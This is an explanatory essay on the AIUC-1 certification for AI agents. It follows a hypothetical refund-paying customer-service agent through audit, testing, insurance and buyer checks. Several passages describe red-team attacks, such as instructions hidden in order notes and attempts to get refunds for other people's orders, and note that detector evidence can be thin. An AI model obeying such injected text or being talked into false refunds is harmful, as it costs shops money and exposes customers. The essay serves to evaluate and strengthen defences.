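Suppose a software company sells online shops an agent that answers customers' questions and pays refunds. The furniture shop is thinking of buying it instead of maintaining its own, and the vendor wants a certificate to reassure buyers like the shop. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says the certification process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

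The vendor first decides what the audit will cover and completes a scoping questionnaire with its auditor. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest. The refund agent talks to the public and moves money, so it would probably have to meet more requirements than an internal tool with little access to data.

AIUC's staff then gather the vendor's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, look for gaps, and help the vendor close them. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits against the standard, describes a version in *AIUC-1 Certification Services* where the auditor does more of this work.

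Next, AIUC attacks the agent to test for invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful answers. For the refund agent, a tester might hide instructions in the notes on an order, or try to get a refund for somebody else's table. Before the audit is complete, the vendor fixes the weaknesses the testers find.

The auditor also examines documents and the running system. Sensiba says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. But the evidence for a single requirement can be thin. One mandatory requirement is to prevent outsiders from probing the agent or copying its answers at scale. myctrl.tools' *Prevent AI endpoint scraping*, which reproduces the standard's text, lists a screenshot of the detection system or a configuration file as typical evidence. A screenshot can show that the vendor has installed a detector, but not whether it works.

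The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided that the agent undergoes new technical tests at least every three months. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a retest, so buyers don't know whether the vendor would lose its certificate or get time to fix the agent.

The frontier model behind a product can change in the three months between retests. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in about two months, and a vendor could switch models the day after a retest. AIUC-1 requires companies to test changes before deployment only if the changes need formal review, and each company documents for itself which changes those are. A vendor could leave model updates off its list, though this would go against AIUC's own advice to the Financial Stability Board, and a careful auditor might object.

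### What the tests can establish

KPMG's certified agent, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 tests, and UiPath's products went through more than 2,000. Neither company says how many tests its agents failed or how many attempts the testers had at each scenario. Mindgard says the full library has more than 5,000 scenarios and points out that many are versions of the same attack.

If testers divided UiPath's 2,000 scenarios evenly among the three products it names and the five kinds of failure that AIUC tests for, each combination would get about 133 scenarios, almost the same as the 129 web environments in Anthropic's browser test. Even if none of those 133 scenarios produced a failure, the true failure rate for that combination could be as high as about 2.2%. It could be higher if the scenarios were variations on a few attacks, because an agent that resists one version will often resist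 the others.

Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. Tests on this scale can't support such a general claim. They can show that an agent resists common attacks most of the time, which may be enough for an agent that drafts replies but is less reassuring for one that pays refunds, because dishonest customers can keep trying.

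AIUC's tests have a big advantage over much of the evidence in system cards because they cover the agent in production, with its instructions, filters and tools in place. The results therefore include cases in which several safeguards fail together. Few other outside tests do this for companies that build on an API.

### Guardrails against catastrophic misuse

Most of AIUC-1 concerns harm to the company that uses an agent or to its customers, but the Society domain is mainly about harm to everyone else. One of its two requirements covers cyberattacks and the other covers catastrophic misuse. In its template *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, the compliance software vendor Aguardic interprets catastrophic misuse as including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers' frontier safety frameworks cover the same dangers. Mindgard describes the Society domain as dealing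 with bias and unfair effects on groups, which doesn't match the wording of either requirement.

CompliancePoint's version of the text requires a company to "implement or document guardrails" against each kind of misuse. The words "or document" seem to let a company describe protections that somebody else operates, including its model supplier's refusals and filters. If so, the refund agent's vendor could meet both requirements with a short document explaining that its supplier blocks requests for malware and weapons.

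Relying on the supplier often makes sense, because the vendor has no virologists and a second biology filter on a refund agent would achieve very little. But the vendor needs to know which of the supplier's safeguards apply to its use, since that can depend on its level of access, whether it sends safety identifiers and where its software sends refused requests.

AIUC-1 doesn't clearly require the vendor to check any of this. One requirement covers due diligence on model suppliers, but CompliancePoint lists its subjects as data handling, personal data, security and compliance. Another requires companies to keep model cards and similar documents. The vendor could file OpenAI's system card without checking whether the safeguards it describes cover the refund agent.

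The quarterly tests may not fill the gap either. Testers must check for the high-risk outputs defined in the company's risk taxonomy, its list of what could go wrong, so they would test for help with malware if the company had listed it. According to myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy*, every agent needs such a list, and the company can meet that requirement with documents alone, namely the list and records of quarterly reviews. The suggested entries include angry responses, offensive content, and legal or financial advice, which suit a customer-service agent better than one that could write attack code.

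The company also needs an acceptable-use policy. The evidence listed in myctrl.tools' *Establish AI acceptable use policy* includes the policy, which may be part of the terms of service, and the settings of a system that detects violations. A working detector would be a safeguard against misuse, and would be stronger evidence than a document about the supplier's filters.

The Society requirements cover the same subject as OpenAI's biology argument for ChatGPT agent but require far less evidence. AIUC probably took the subject from frontier AI developers, given where its founders had worked. It could also have come from NIST, since AIUC-1 draws on NIST's framework and NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI also covers weapons.

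The weak evidence hardly matters for a refund agent, but it matters more for coding products, which would be more useful to a criminal. KPMG lists Cursor, a coding tool, and Lovable, which builds software from a user's description, among the companies with certificates. Their customers have little reason to ask how the companies met the cyber requirement, because the victims of an attack would usually be other people.

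### Objections to the certificate

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, set out the main objections in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data the audit covers. The refund agent's vendor could certify a version that only looks up orders, then sell the refund feature separately. The certificate would be genuine, but a shop that switched on refunds would have no audit evidence about the riskiest feature.

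A narrow scope is not dishonest in itself. The danger is that buyers see the certificate without the scope.

Zeltser also objects that vendors choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. An auditor known for being difficult might lose clients to one that promises a fast audit. Zeltser thinks similar promises have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, on which AIUC-1 is partly modeled.

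Documents alone can satisfy the risk taxonomy requirement in the Safety domain and seem to be enough for both requirements in the Society domain, which is a further objection to the certification. The objection doesn't apply to Safety as a whole, because under three of that domain's 12 requirements, companies must have outsiders test the agent every three months.

The most serious objection comes from Zack Korman, a security researcher, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. AIUC also approves the auditors and, by Schellman's account, helps companies fix the gaps it later tests for. It might lose a customer if it fails a company that has paid for this help.

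Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. Inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and certificates could become too easy to get for the same reason. Zeltser doesn't cite any certificate that AIUC should have refused, though, and advises buyers to treat a report as useful evidence that somebody tested the agent's controls.

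### Auditors and the AICPA

Involving more organisations could make the process more independent. Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow auditors, and the British standards organisation BSI advertises the service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, before giving Sensiba full accreditation. Such a check can catch a careless auditor. But AIUC decides which auditors to accredit, whereas ANAB, a US body that doesn't write the standard, can accredit auditors for ISO/IEC 42001.

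In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry of cloud providers' security assessments. That makes certificates easier to find, but the Alliance helped develop the standard, so it isn't a fully independent judge of it.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC in October. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, so a buyer could get evidence about a vendor's general security and its agent together (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organisations say it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

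The partnership may answer Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. It would do less to answer Korman's complaint if AIUC still ran the tests and earned money from the insurance. It could also spread AIUC-1 among accountants and their software suppliers, some of which already have certificates. A month after the announcement, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn a certificate, Bramwell reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

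### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance makes them stricter, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. This argument would be strong if AIUC paid the claims, but Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner insurer issues the policy and pays the claims, and the reports name Beazley as one partner. AIUC designs the cover, prices the risk and earns a commission, which may include a bonus when losses are low.

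An example with invented figures shows how much this changes the incentive. Customers pay $10 million a year in premiums. AIUC receives 15% of that, or $1.5 million, plus a $500,000 bonus if claims stay below $5 million. If claims reach $8 million, the insurer pays all of them. AIUC keeps its $1.5 million but loses the bonus, which equals about 6% of the claims.

AIUC would therefore have some reason to avoid certifying dangerous agents, but a much weaker one than the founders suggest. AIUC could lose more over time if the insurer ended the partnership after a few bad years. The insurer may be the better safeguard, because it pays when a certified agent fails and so has good reason to find out whether the certificate predicts losses.

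Insurance also provides this check only where companies buy it. If a certified company has no policy, neither AIUC nor the insurer pays when its agent fails. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to earn the certificate and the first to buy the insurance. Even an insured company might never face a claim from the victims of a cyberattack planned with its agent, because they might not know which tool the attacker used. The financial incentive is probably weakest for harms in the Society domain.

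### What a buyer can learn

If the refund agent's vendor shows the furniture shop a certificate, the shop can conclude that people outside the vendor attacked some version of the agent and that an auditor examined how the vendor runs it. Many vendors can't offer this assurance. For anything more specific, the shop needs the documents behind the certificate or its own test.

| The shop's question | Where to look |
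|---|---|
| Did the tests include the refund tool? | The scope in the audit report |
| How often did attacks succeed? | The technical results, which the vendor receives and could share |
| Has the vendor changed the model since? | The vendor's change records and the latest quarterly retest |
| Who blocks requests for malware? | The vendor's evidence for the Society requirements |
| Will the agent believe false stories about broken tables? | A trial with the shop's own orders and refund rules |

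Zeltser warns that a report that refers only to "the agent", without naming its tools, model versions and data flows, usually won't cover what the buyer will use. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. The last question in the table would remain open even with a perfect report, because the shop sets its own refund limits.

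Insurance claims could eventually show whether certified agents cause less harm than others, but only with data from many companies. If 10% of uncertified companies and 5% of certified ones had a claim in a year, a comparison of 100 companies in each group would find about ten claims against five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take more than 400 companies in each group.

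The comparison would also have to account for other differences between certified and uncertified companies. Mindgard describes the early adopters as large companies with mature security, which would probably have fewer incidents than average even without a certificate. An insurer could partly correct for this by comparing companies of similar size whose agents have similar tools, or by following the same companies before and after certification.

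A single serious incident at a certified company would be harder to interpret. It would be evidence against AIUC-1 if the certified agent failed in a way the testers had supposedly covered, but weaker evidence if the company had added a tool since the last test or if a different product had failed.

AIUC already has data that would be useful sooner. If 50 certified agents each faced 1,000 scenarios a quarter, their retests would produce 200,000 results a year. Without naming any company, AIUC could publish the success rate for each type of attack, the number of agents that failed a retest, and what happened to their certificates. Buyers could then see whether agents get safer after certification, and whether AIUC ever withdraws a certificate from a paying customer.
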